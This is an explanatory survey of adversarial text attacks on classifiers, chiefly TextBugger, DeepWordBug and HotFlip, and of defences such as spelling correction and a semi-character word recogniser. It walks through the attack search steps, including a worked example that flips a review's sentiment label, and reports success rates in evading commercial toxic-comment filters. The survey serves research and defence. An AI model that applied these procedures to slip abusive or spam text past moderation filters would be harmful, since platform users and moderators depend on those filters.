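# Searching for adversarial text one input at a time, and how spelling checks and semantic analysis detect it

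## Adversarial text, and two ways of producing it

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. Online platforms use classifiers to filter spam and abusive comments, sort news by topic, and separate favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. Most modern classifiers are neural networks trained on thousands of correctly labelled texts. For each new text, the network computes a probability for every label, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest probability. For example, *TextBugger* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) describes a commercial service that outputs three numbers, for "positive", "neutral" and "negative", which add up to 1.

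Small edits can change that answer. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a film review that reads, "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." A neural network trained on film reviews correctly labelled it negative, but labelled it positive when "film" was changed to "films". Any reader would still read it as advice not to see the film. Adversarial text is text edited like this, so that a classifier mislabels it but a human reader would still give it the original label. The classifier under attack is called the victim classifier.

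The formal definition has two conditions. Write f for the victim classifier, so that f(x) is its answer for a text x, and suppose that this answer is correct. The attacker looks for an edited text x′ such that

f(x′) ≠ f(x) and S(x, x′) ≥ ε.

Here the function S scores how similar two texts are, and ε is the lowest score the attacker will accept. Li and colleagues use this definition, and *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) gives it in nearly the same notation. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label counts as success, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one, such as "not spam".

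The similarity condition stands in for a human reader, since an attacker cannot ask one to judge thousands of candidates. S usually comes from a sentence encoder, a neural network that turns each text into an embedding, which is a vector positioned so that texts with similar uses lie close together. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors. It is only a rough substitute for a reader's judgment. Morris and colleagues found that an attack with such a threshold had still turned a "surprisingly romantic ride" into a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". They also point out that an edit can keep a text's meaning and still change its correct label, as when "why" becomes "wherefore" in a passage that a classifier must sort as Modern or Early Modern English.

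### Why text is harder to attack than images

Researchers first found adversarial examples in images. TextAttack's documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* shows a photograph of a pig that an image classifier labels "airliner" with a little well-chosen noise added. A person cannot tell the altered photograph from the original.

Text has no close equivalent to the small pixel changes used against images. Pixel values are numbers, so an attacker can compute which way to change each one and keep the change too small for the eye to notice. Nothing lies halfway between "film" and "films", so an attacker on text has to try whole replacements. With one exception, the reader can also see every replacement, because, as Morris and colleagues put it, two different sequences of text are never entirely indistinguishable. *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*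 (Roth, Gao and colleagues, 2021) lists the exception, attacks that insert invisible characters or swap a letter for an identical-looking one, which changes the string the computer processes but not what appears on the screen.

A word also carries far more meaning than a pixel. Changing "worst" to "better" reverses a review, but a careless attack may make that change. Li and colleagues found that some word embeddings place the two words close together, since they occur in similar sentences.

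Most attackers on text cannot hide the edit from someone who has both the original and the altered text. What they need from the altered text depends on their purpose. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) contrasts two cases. Someone slipping abuse past a filter needs only the victim to understand it, whereas someone writing a phishing email also needs it to look plausible.

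### Levels of edit and the parts of a search

Surveys usually sort attacks by the size of the unit the attacker changes. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with the review "The movie was absolutely fantastic and I loved it!" A character-level edit changes "fantastic" to "f4ntastic", and a word-level edit replaces "movie" with "film". Sentence-level attacks paraphrase a sentence or add a new one.

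Whether an attack edits characters or swaps whole words largely determines which kind of check can detect it. Below, "spelling check" means any test or correction that acts on strings that are not known words. "Semantic analysis" means any test of whether words fit their context or ordinary language, for instance by their frequency, their probability under a language model, or their embeddings. Most character-level edits produce non-words, but some produce dictionary words. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) gives the example of "dumb" changed to "dub". Word-level attacks replace one dictionary word with another, so a spelling check has nothing to act on.

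TextAttack, an open-source Python library that reimplements published attacks, describes every attack as a combination of four parts:

- a goal function, which determines whether the attack has succeeded (for example, whether the label is now wrong);
- a transformation, which generates candidate edits, such as every synonym of a given word in a lexical database;
- constraints, which throw out unacceptable candidates, such as those that change more than 75% of the words;
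- a search method, which fixes the order in which the attack tries the candidates. A greedy search, for instance, keeps the best change found so far and moves on to another word.

The search needs feedback from the victim classifier. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and gradients, and can use them to compute which words matter most. A black-box attacker has only the outputs, and testing each candidate takes one query (a call to the classifier). TextAttack's documentation reports a character-level attack on a neural network classifier, using 200 film reviews of about 19 words each. The network had labelled 157 of them correctly. The attack succeeded on 128 of those, or 81.5%, reducing the network's accuracy from 78.5% to 14.5%. On average, it changed 15.5% of the words and needed 32.7 queries to find a successful edit.

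A success rate like that is hard to interpret without knowing the attack's constraints. TextAttack's developers warn against comparing its ready-made attacks directly, since a higher rate may come from looser constraints rather than a better search. The constraints also matter to the defender, because an attack may have already put its edits through a form of semantic analysis. For example, one attack on TextAttack's list, a genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues, limits perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model.

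### One input at a time, or one attack for all

In the run on film reviews, each successful edit was specific to one review, and the attacker would have had to start again for another. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (Le, Park and Lee, 2020) calls methods of this kind instance-based search. It contrasts them with "learning-based" attacks, which use many examples to prepare something that also works on inputs the attacker has never seen. *Universal Adversarial Perturbation for Text Classification* (2019) similarly distinguishes sample-dependent from universal perturbations. The name "input-agnostic attack" fits the second kind best here, because the attacker prepares the attack once and can then use it on new texts.

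The preparation can produce either a universal trigger or a trained generator. A universal trigger is a fixed short phrase that changes the classifier's answer when the attacker adds it to almost any input. A trained generator is a second neural network that writes an adversarial text for each input it receives. Roth and colleagues left generators out of their survey because the four-part scheme does not extend to them easily.

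Finding a universal trigger also takes a search, but over a whole collection of texts at once. The two families differ in how many inputs the result works on and when the attacker does the work. With instance-based search, the attacker's work grows with every message sent.

### What the defender has to go on

The attacker can compare x with x′, but the defender, who runs the classifier, receives only x′ and does not know whether an original x ever existed.

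Morris and colleagues divide the constraints on adversarial text into four kinds: preserved meaning, overlap of characters, grammaticality, and non-suspicion, which requires that the text does not look altered. Measuring the first two requires both the original and the altered text, which only the attacker has. The defender, who sees only x′, can check whether it is grammatical and whether it looks altered. Morris and colleagues' examples alter Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Replacing "summer's" with "winter's" changes the meaning, but a reader who didn't know the sonnet would find nothing wrong with the line.

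Detection from x′ alone therefore assumes that an attack leaves the text measurably abnormal. *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023) describes this geometrically, with adversarial edits pushing a text off the "manifold" of normal data, roughly the region that ordinary texts occupy. Experiments with people suggest that the assumption holds for only some edits. Morris and colleagues gave judges an even mix of real film reviews and reviews altered by synonym swaps. According to Tonni and colleagues, the judges were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Seven of ten judges marked an altered review containing the phrase "paper lean favours qualities" as computer-altered, but they split five to five on another altered review.

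Ordinary text can also look abnormal. People misspell words and use rare ones, and a sentence that would seem normal in a young child's homework looks odd in an academic paper.

One defense against x′ is a detector, which classifies text as adversarial or ordinary. The defender can then reject adversarial text or send it to a moderator. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) describes a detector by Rosenberg and colleagues that runs the victim classifier on both the text and a "squeezed" variant, and flags the text if the two confidence scores differ significantly.

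A corrector rewrites the text, for instance by replacing unknown strings with dictionary words, and passes the result to the classifier without deciding whether the original was adversarial. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) lists several studies that used spelling checkers for this.

Developers can also leave the text alone and make the classifier itself more robust. They usually do this through adversarial training, which adds adversarial texts with their correct labels to the training data. The classifier's accuracy on attacked texts is the natural measure for both correction and adversarial training, but detectors need separate measures.

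### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each text a score, and the defender chooses the threshold above which a text is flagged. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that it flags.

Suppose a detector gives four adversarial texts the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five ordinary texts the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags three of the four adversarial texts and one of the five ordinary ones, so its true positive rate is 75% and its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four adversarial texts but raises the false positive rate to 40%.

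Both rates depend on the threshold, so researchers also report the AUC (area under the curve), which does not. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial text scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary one. The nine texts form 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the adversarial text scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 85%. A detector that scored texts at random would get 50%.

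The false positive rate matters more than it may seem to, because attacks are usually rare. If 100 of 10,000 messages are adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 90 attacks and 495 ordinary messages, so only about 15% of its alarms are correct.

### The two claims

One claim to test is that spelling checks and semantic analysis easily catch the edits that instance-based search produces, and several papers assert part of it. In *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Text Attacks* (2021), Yang, Liu and colleagues write that a spelling checker installed before the classifier can easily detect and remove misspelt words. *FireBERT* (2020) describes misspelling as an attack "easily thwarted with preprocessing". *Perturbations in the Wild* takes the same view of attacks that add accents or use look-alike letters, and *On The Empirical Effectiveness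 of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022) makes a similar claim about grammar errors and grammar checkers. TextAttack's documentation reports only that "some researchers" have raised the concern about typos.

All five statements are about text with something visibly wrong. None covers a correctly spelt, grammatical synonym, so the claim about semantic analysis goes well beyond them. "Easily" should also mean a high true positive rate at a low false positive rate, preferably against an adaptive attacker, one who knows about the detector and takes it into account.

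Two papers cast doubt on the other claim, that input-agnostic attacks arose because instance-based edits were so easy to catch. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) describes the universal triggers of earlier work as often ungrammatical and easy to distinguish from natural text, and *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) also calls them easy for a human to detect. Le and colleagues explain the appeal of learned attacks by their success rate, their transfer between models and the resources they need.

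Seven cases are relevant to the two claims. Five of them match an attack with the checks that should catch it: TextBugger, which misspells words, with a spelling corrector, and TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, with two detectors, one based on word frequency and the other on context. The other two are universal triggers and DARCY, a detector built for them. They are included because DARCY's developers also ran a spelling check and a semantic check on the triggers, which measured whether these newer attacks are harder to catch.

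## TextBugger: searching for misspellings that change a classifier's answer

TextBugger finds the words that a classifier relies on most, then misspells them or replaces them with words of similar meaning until the label changes. Li and colleagues posted it in 2018 and presented it at a security conference in February 2019. Two earlier attacks, HotFlip and DeepWordBug, had already misled classifiers by changing a few characters.

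### HotFlip and DeepWordBug

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) attacked a classifier that reads text character by character. A text of 200 characters in an alphabet of 70 allows 13,800 single-character replacements, and testing each one would take a separate run of the classifier. HotFlip instead estimates all their effects from one run and one gradient computation.

The estimate concerns the loss J, a number that rises as the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability. The classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for every character in the alphabet. The entry for the character actually present is 1 and the rest are 0. Replacing character a with character b therefore lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. The gradient contains the rate at which J changes with each entry, so the change in loss is roughly

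ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾

where x is the one-hot vector at that position. HotFlip picks the position and the new character for which this difference is largest. The estimate is first-order, meaning that it extends the current slope in a straight line, so the true change may differ. To combine several edits, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one and keeps the ten most promising partial solutions at every step.

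The experiment attacked a classifier that sorted news articles into four subjects. Replacing "mood" with "mooP" in a sentence about a township's anniversary changed its answer from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Sci/Tech", at 95%. When HotFlip could change up to 10% of an article's characters, it made the classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of articles. Human readers hardly noticed a difference in content, with a median accuracy of 87.49% on the originals and 85.71% on the altered articles. HotFlip needs white-box access. Other researchers later used the same estimate to build universal triggers.

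DeepWordBug needs only the classifier's outputs. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, gave each word a score for its importance. One of their scores replaces the word with a marker for "unknown" and records how far the classifier's confidence F falls:

score(xᵢ) = F(x₁, …, xᵢ, …, xₙ) − F(x₁, …, unknown, …, xₙ)

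Other scores measure how much the classifier's confidence changes when the word is added to the end of the words before it, or to the start of the words after it. DeepWordBug then misspells the highest-scoring words by swapping two adjacent letters, or by substituting, deleting or inserting a letter at random. It continues until it reaches a fixed limit on character edits, without checking along the way whether the label has changed.

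With an allowance of 30, DeepWordBug reduced the accuracy of a word-based neural network on news articles from 90.5% to 24.8%. Misspelling randomly chosen words reduced it only to 89.3%, so the attack depends on which words it misspells.

### How TextBugger searches

TextBugger's black-box version needs the confidence values that a service returns with its labels. It works through each text as follows:

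1. Split the text into sentences and query the classifier with each one separately. Discard the sentences whose label differs from that of the whole text, and rank the others by the classifier's confidence.
2. In the highest-ranked sentence, delete each word in turn and record how far the confidence in the correct label falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall.
3. Generate up to five edited versions of the top word, query the classifier with each, and keep the one that lowers the confidence most.
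4. Compare the new text with the original. If their similarity has fallen to 0.8 or below, give up on this text. If the label has changed, stop with success. Otherwise go on to the next word and, when the sentence runs out, to the next sentence.

The white-box version replaces the first two steps with a gradient computation, which ranks all the words at once.

The five kinds of edit are these, with Li and colleagues' own examples for the word "foolish":

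| Edit | What the attacker does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted space | Puts a space inside the word | f oolish |
| Deletion | Removes a letter other than the first or last | folish |
| Swap | Exchanges two adjacent letters, leaving the first and last in place | fooilsh |
| Look-alike character | Replaces a letter with a similar-looking character or a neighbouring key | fo0lish |
| Neighbouring word | Replaces the word with one of its five nearest neighbours in an embedding space | silly |

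TextBugger swaps letters only in words of more than four letters. It is meant to insert spaces only in words of fewer than six, since a longer word might split into two real ones, but the paper's own example, "f oolish", breaks this rule.

For example, a classifier might label the one-sentence review "The script is weak and the ending is awful" negative with a confidence of 0.97. All confidence values in this example are invented. Because the review has only one sentence, this query also gives the sentence's score.

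TextBugger next deletes each of the nine words in turn, which takes nine queries. Without "awful" the confidence falls to 0.71, and without "weak" to 0.80. No other deletion lowers it by more than 0.02. The attack therefore starts with "awful" and, if the label holds, continues with "weak":

| Word under attack | Edited version | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| awful | aw ful | 0.66 |
| awful | awul | 0.69 |
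| awful | afwul | 0.70 |
| awful | @wful | **0.64** |
| awful | terrible | 0.96 |
| weak | wea k | **0.41** |
| weak | wek | 0.44 |
| weak | we@k | 0.43 |
| weak | weaker | 0.62 |

The attack keeps "@wful", but the classifier still labels the review negative, with confidence 0.64. "Weak" is too short for a swap, so it has only four edited versions, which the attack tests alongside "@wful". The best of them, "wea k", lowers the confidence in "negative" below 0.5, so the classifier labels the review positive. If the similarity to the original is still above 0.8, the attack has succeeded with "The script is wea k and the ending is @wful." The search took 1 + 9 + 5 + 4 = 19 queries. The similarity checks add no queries because the attacker runs the sentence encoder on their own computer.

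Ranking the sentences first saves queries on longer texts. Suppose a 216-word review, about the average length in one of Li and colleagues' collections, has twelve sentences of 18 words each. If the attack succeeds after ten edits in two sentences, it needs at most 1 + 12 + 36 + 50 = 99 queries. Deleting each word of the review would take 216 queries before the attacker tested any edits. Li and colleagues say the computation grows more slowly than the length of the text, though scoring the sentences alone takes one query per sentence.

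An attacker can avoid most of these queries by running the search on their own classifier and sending only the finished texts to the target. Film reviews that Li and colleagues altered to mislead their own models also misled commercial services and other models, but only in 14.5% to 39.5% of cases.

According to the survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications*, the main difference between TextBugger and DeepWordBug is how they rank words. Another difference is that DeepWordBug picks a misspelling at random, which Li and colleagues argue is why it has to change more words.

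### Why misspelling a word works

A word-based classifier has one embedding for each word in a fixed vocabulary, and it gives every string outside that vocabulary the embedding of a single "unknown" token. "Awul", "afwul" and "@wful" all become that token, so the classifier can no longer use "awful" as evidence. A human reader can still recognize the word from its remaining letters.

Nearly every random misspelling has this effect. Gao and colleagues point out that there are about 8 billion possible strings of seven letters, while a classifier's dictionary often contains no more than 50,000 words. Their experiments are consistent with this explanation, since neither the type of misspelling nor the size of the vocabulary, between 5,000 and 20,000 words, made much difference to DeepWordBug's success. Swaps did, however, use up the allowance twice as fast as other misspellings.

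The unknown token can also be evidence for a label. In an email collection that Gao and colleagues used, 70% of the unknown tokens occurred in spam. Misspelling a word there removes that word's evidence and adds a little evidence for "spam", so the attack was better at making ordinary email look like spam than the reverse. The classifier gave 90% of the adversarial emails in this collection a wrong label with a confidence above 0.9, so a filter that rejected low-confidence answers would have missed most of them.

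Classifiers that read individual characters have no unknown token, but misspellings can still mislead them. They compute an embedding for any string from its letters, and changing one letter can change that embedding greatly. When Ebrahimi and colleagues changed "local" to "loral", the nearest words in the classifier's embedding space were "moral" and "coral", not "local". DeepWordBug reduced the accuracy of a character-based network by an average of 48% of its original value, compared with 68% for the word-based one.

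### Models that split words into pieces

Most language models since 2018 have split text into subwords rather than whole words or single characters. BERT, released by Google that year, has a vocabulary of common words and word fragments, and its tokenizer splits any other string into fragments from that list. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives the example of "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", which is split into "nat", "ue" and "e". Here too the model loses the evidence of the original word, but it receives three irrelevant fragments instead of one unknown token.

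The damage depends on where the typo falls. "Robustnesss", with an extra s, is split into "robust", "ness" and "s", which preserves most of the word. *Adv-BERT* (2020) tested how much the choice of word matters in sentences from film reviews. BERT's accuracy was 92.9% on clean text. One typo per sentence reduced this to 91.7% when placed in the least informative word, 86.1% in a random word, and 69.0% in the most informative word. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) reduced a BERT sentiment classifier's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8% with a single adversarially chosen character edit, and proposed a trained word recogniser as a defense.

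Vulnerability to typos also depends on the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*'s (2025) comparisons, tokenizers that keep whole words together tended to be more vulnerable, since one changed character can break a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. Tokenizers that use smaller pieces split the misspelt word more consistently.

Large language models can often reconstruct a broken word. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) studied models that retain competitive accuracy on multiple-choice questions even when they receive the text as single characters, and attributed this to the models recovering whole words internally. This ability limits the damage from typos most in simple classification. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) found that a 10% typo rate hardly affected the Qwen models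 when they judged whether one sentence follows from another. At a 70% rate, the same models' accuracy on mathematical problems fell from around 40% to around 27%.

*Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) found a similar contrast in a model with 70 billion parameters. Letter-swap typos lowered its accuracy on school mathematics by 13 percentage points, while its accuracy on yes-or-no questions was stable. Newer frontier models also lost accuracy when given character-level typos. Both papers applied typos at set rates instead of searching for the most damaging ones, which TextBugger does, so their classification results probably understate the damage a deliberate attacker could do.

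### Results on the commercial services of 2018

Li and colleagues tested TextBugger on ten sentiment services and models and on five toxic-comment detectors. On long film reviews, it succeeded at least 65.7% of the time against each of the ten, and every time against Amazon's and Microsoft's services. Against Amazon's, it changed 1.2% of the words and took 4.61 seconds per review. DeepWordBug, which changed 10% of the words, succeeded 68.1% of the time against Amazon's service and 56.3% against Microsoft's.

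TextBugger succeeded less often against toxic-comment detectors. Its success rates ranged from 58.2% to 82.1%, with 60.1% on the Perspective API, Google's service for scoring how toxic a comment is. According to Li and colleagues, inserted spaces worked best on Microsoft's and Amazon's services, and look-alike characters worked best on IBM's.

Human readers still understood the altered texts. In a study with 297 paid participants, readers gave 94.9% of the adversarial texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of the unaltered ones. They noticed about 30% of the inserted errors, and added spaces were the easiest to notice.

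These figures describe the systems in 2018. Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies, which replied that they would fix them in the next version. Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, announced in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will close after 31 December 2026. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the closure means for research that has used the service as a measuring tool. The attack remains easy to run on newer models because TextAttack includes it as a ready-made recipe.

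### What spelling correction repairs

The unknown token that makes the attack work also makes it detectable, because a string missing from the classifier's vocabulary is probably missing from an ordinary dictionary too, and a dictionary lookup will flag it. HotFlip practically guarantees this, because Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a character edit only if the result was not a known word, to avoid changing the text's meaning.

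Detecting a misspelling is easier than correcting it, because detection requires only checking that a string such as "awul" is not a word, while correcting it requires identifying the intended word. Gao and colleagues tested correction by running DeepWordBug's output through a freely available autocorrection program before it reached the classifier. The classifier sorted news articles into four subjects, with an accuracy of 88.45% on unaltered articles.

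| Edit to each chosen word | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy after autocorrection |
|---|---|---|
| One letter inserted | 12.28% | 82.07% |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | 14.77% | 77.34% |
| One letter substituted | 12.28% | 74.85% |
| One letter deleted | 14.06% | 62.43% |
| Two letters substituted | 11.90% | 54.54% |
| Two letters deleted | 14.25% | 33.67% |

Spelling correction undid most of the damage from a single inserted letter, but only about a quarter of the damage from two deleted letters, which leave less of the word to guess from. An attacker can therefore weaken the corrector with heavier edits, though words with more letters missing are also harder for people to read. Gao and colleagues also note that their autocorrector could not process texts in batches, which made it slow on large volumes.

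Li and colleagues used a stronger corrector, a commercial service from Microsoft. Microsoft's *Try out the spell check capabilities with Bing Spell Search API v7* identifies it as Bing Spell Check and advertises that it can fix "homonyms and other hard-to-spot errors in context". Microsoft's *Using the Bing Spell Check API* says most spelling checkers rely on dictionary-based rules, while this one used machine learning and statistical translation. Nobody can repeat the experiment with the same service because Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs in August 2025.

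The table shows how often each attack succeeded, before and after correction:

| Texts and target | TextBugger before | TextBugger after | DeepWordBug before | DeepWordBug after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Long film reviews** | | | | |
| Google | 70.1% | 22.2% | 43.6% | 15.9% |
| IBM Watson | 97.1% | 27.1% | 34.5% | 12.2% |
| Microsoft Azure | 100.0% | 32.2% | 56.3% | 15.9% |
| Amazon AWS | 100.0% | 20.8% | 68.1% | 9.8% |
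| fastText | 85.4% | 21.1% | 67.0% | 13.6% |
| **Short film reviews** | | | | |
| Google | 86.9% | 38.2% | 67.3% | 26.9% |
| IBM Watson | 98.8% | 36.3% | 70.8% | 17.7% |
| Microsoft Azure | 96.8% | 30.8% | 71.3% | 13.8% |
| Amazon AWS | 95.7% | 31.1% | 69.1% | 22.1% |
| fastText | 65.5% | 28.6% | 37.0% | 10.2% |
| **Toxic comments** | | | | |
| Perspective | 60.1% | 35.6% | 33.5% | 16.5% |
| IBM | 61.8% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 4.3% |
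| fastText | 58.2% | 29.0% | 31.8% | 13.9% |
| ParallelDots | 82.1% | 40.3% | 79.3% | 35.1% |
| Aylien | 68.4% | 42.7% | 53.1% | 30.4% |

Spelling correction reduced TextBugger's success rate on every target. The relative drop was 79% on Amazon's service with long reviews but only 41% on Perspective, where more than a third of the attacks still worked. TextBugger still succeeded more often than DeepWordBug on every target, though its success rate had also been higher before correction.

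These results measure repair, and detection could be much easier. If an attack misspells ten words in a review and the checker recognises nine of them as errors, the tenth may still be enough to change the label, but a detector that counts unknown strings could flag the review because of the other nine.

Such a detector would also raise false alarms. In the texts from Li and colleagues' reader study, 34.5% of the errors predated the attack, and names and slang would cause more false alarms. Neither team measured how many ordinary texts a spelling check would flag, or how often correction changes the label of an unaltered text, so their experiments cannot show that a spelling check catches these attacks at a low false positive rate.

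### The edits that survived

The Microsoft service corrected some kinds of edit far more often than others. The edits it corrected most often were inserted spaces in film reviews and deletions in toxic comments. It corrected fewer than 40% of the swaps in comments aimed at Perspective and Aylien. It corrected fewer than 10% of neighbouring-word edits, most of which contain no spelling error, even though it took context into account. Li and colleagues partly attribute TextBugger's lead over DeepWordBug after correction to these edits, because DeepWordBug only misspells words.

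Both teams applied their correctors to texts that the attacks had written against an unprotected classifier. An adaptive attacker would search against the classifier and corrector together, keeping only edits that still worked after correction. Li and colleagues suggest that attackers could use more neighbouring-word edits in general, and more swaps against Perspective and Aylien, but tested neither change.

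Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts*, name adversarial training and spelling checks as the two major defenses for text. When Li and colleagues retrained a toxic-comment classifier with 2,000 adversarial texts added to its training data, the share of adversarial texts that misled it fell from 94.8% to 11.0%. Ebrahimi and colleagues also retrained their classifier, but then ran HotFlip again to search for edits that would mislead the new version. HotFlip's success rate fell only from 98.16% to 69.32%. The two results are not directly comparable because the models and attacks differ, but they suggest that a defense that stops old adversarial texts may do much less against new ones found by searching again.

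Using real words instead of misspellings would get an attacker past most spelling checks, but it makes the search harder. A neighbouring word has to preserve the meaning and still lower the classifier's confidence, and few words do both, so TextBugger used this kind of edit less than most of the others. Ebrahimi and colleagues had already met the same difficulty with a word-level version of HotFlip. They required each replacement to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the original, and they didn't replace function words such as "the". With one or two replacements per sentence, they could mislead their classifier on only 41 film-review sentences, 2% of those it had labelled correctly. TextFooler uses only synonyms, so it had to overcome this shortage of suitable replacements.

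## A word recogniser placed in front of the classifier

Gao et al. and Li et al. used general-purpose spelling correctors and tested them only on texts written to mislead an unprotected classifier. In *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (2019), Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton trained a corrector specifically for adversarial misspellings and let the attacker search for text that would mislead the corrector and classifier together.

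A word recogniser is a spelling corrector placed in front of the classifier. For each word in a text, misspelt or not, it outputs the word the writer probably intended, and the classifier receives only these outputs. Training the recogniser requires no labels, so developers can train it on any large collection of text and put the same recogniser in front of several classifiers.

### How the recogniser encodes a word

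Sakaguchi, Duh and colleagues (2016) introduced the design in *Robsut Wrod Reocginiton via Semi-Character Recurrent Neural Network* and based it on how people read jumbled words. Most readers can make out "Cmabrigde Uinervtisy" because the first and last letters are in place. In an eye-tracking experiment they cite, readers looked at normal words for an average of 236 milliseconds, words with jumbled inner letters for 244, and words with jumbled beginnings for 259.

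The semi-character network, or ScRNN, encodes each word as its first letter, its last letter, and a count of each letter in between, regardless of order. For "University", the counts are two for i and one each for n, v, e, r, s and t. The table shows this encoding for the misspellings of "awful" from the TextBugger example.

| Text | First letter | Inner letters, in any order | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
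| awful | a | f, u, w | l |
| afwul (swap) | a | f, u, w | l |
| awul (deletion) | a | u, w | l |
| @wful (look-alike) | @ | f, u, w | l |
| aw ful (inserted space) | a; f | none; u | w; l |

"Afwul" has the same encoding as "awful", so the swap has no effect on the network's output. Dropping a letter, as in "awul", changes the encoding, and the network has to infer the missing letter from the remaining letters and the surrounding words. Inserting a space makes two words, each with its own encoding.

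A recurrent network then takes the encodings in order, carrying information from one word to the next. Pruthi and colleagues' version processes the text in both directions, so each prediction can use the words before and after. They misspelt the words of ordinary film reviews at random and trained the network to predict the originals. Context matters even without typos, because "form" and "from" have the same encoding.

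Sakaguchi and colleagues tested the network on text in which they had altered every word of more than three letters, except those containing digits. It recovered 99.0% of jumbled words, 96.7% of words with an inserted letter and 85.7% of words with a deleted one. Enchant, a widely used spelling checker, recovered 57.2%, 88.5% and 37.0%. Deletions were the hardest for both to repair, because a form such as "mss" could be "mess", "mass" or "miss".

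### Words the recogniser has not learned

Pruthi and colleagues limited their recogniser to 10,000 words. For anything else it outputs "unknown", and they compared three ways of handling that result:

- pass the original string through to the classifier, misspelt or not;
- replace it with a neutral word, "a", which is about equally common in favourable and unfavourable reviews;
- consult a second recogniser, trained on a larger collection of reviews with a vocabulary of about 78,000 words.

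The second recogniser was less accurate on its own because it had many more words to choose from, but it helped with rare ones. When every longer word in a review had a random typo, the combination got 6.9% of words wrong, compared with 10.2% for pass-through and 10.6% for the neutral word. After the Deadline, the best free spelling corrector they found, got 11.2% wrong.

The lowest error rate did not give the best protection, however. An attacker can try many misspellings of a word and needs only one that changes the label, so it also matters how many different outputs those misspellings produce. Pruthi and colleagues call this the recogniser's sensitivity. If s′₁, …, s′ₙ are the n possible edits of a text, then

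sensitivity = average over texts of [number of distinct values among V(W(s′₁)), …, V(W(s′ₙ))] ÷ n

where W is the recogniser and V converts its output into the form that the classifier takes as input.

Suppose an attacker has 20 misspellings of "awful", and the recogniser restores 17 of them but outputs "unknown" for the other three. If those three are replaced with the neutral word "a", the classifier can receive only "awful" or "a", so the sensitivity is 2/20, or 10%. With pass-through, it can receive "awful" or any of the three misspelt strings, so the sensitivity is 4/20, or 20%. A word-based classifier would turn all three strings into its single unknown token, reducing the sensitivity to 10% again.

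For classifiers that take characters or word pieces as input, sensitivity was 30.3% with pass-through, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word. Using the neutral word caused the most recognition errors but left the attacker the fewest choices.

### Results against one and two edits

The main experiment used short film reviews labelled positive or negative. The attacker could swap two letters, delete or insert one, or replace one with its neighbour on the keyboard. For one-edit attacks, the search tried every permitted edit until the label changed. For two-edit attacks, it kept the most damaging first edit and then tried every edit to the remaining words. This search is more thorough than TextBugger's but makes far fewer changes. The table gives BERT's accuracy.

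| Defense | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Extra training on random typos | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Adversarial training | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, pass-through | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
| Recogniser, second recogniser | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word | 88.3% | **75.0%** | **68.0%** |

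The results for attacks that only swap letters are consistent with the recogniser's encoding. When the recogniser replaced unrecognised words with a neutral word, accuracy stayed at 88.3% however the attacker swapped letters. When it passed unrecognised words through unchanged, accuracy fell from 89.8% to 85.5% because those words reached BERT with their letters still scrambled.

Placing an ordinary corrector, After the Deadline, in front of a word-based network reduced its accuracy under one edit from 58.6% to 55.8%. The corrector probably did harm because the network already turned most misspellings into one unknown token, whereas a corrector that guesses wrongly lets the attacker choose among real words.

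The recogniser also worked on a second task, deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. On 200 examples, two edits reduced BERT's accuracy from 89.0% to 31.0%. With the recogniser and pass-through, accuracy was still 81.5%, compared with 61.6% with After the Deadline.

### Edits outside the assumed limits

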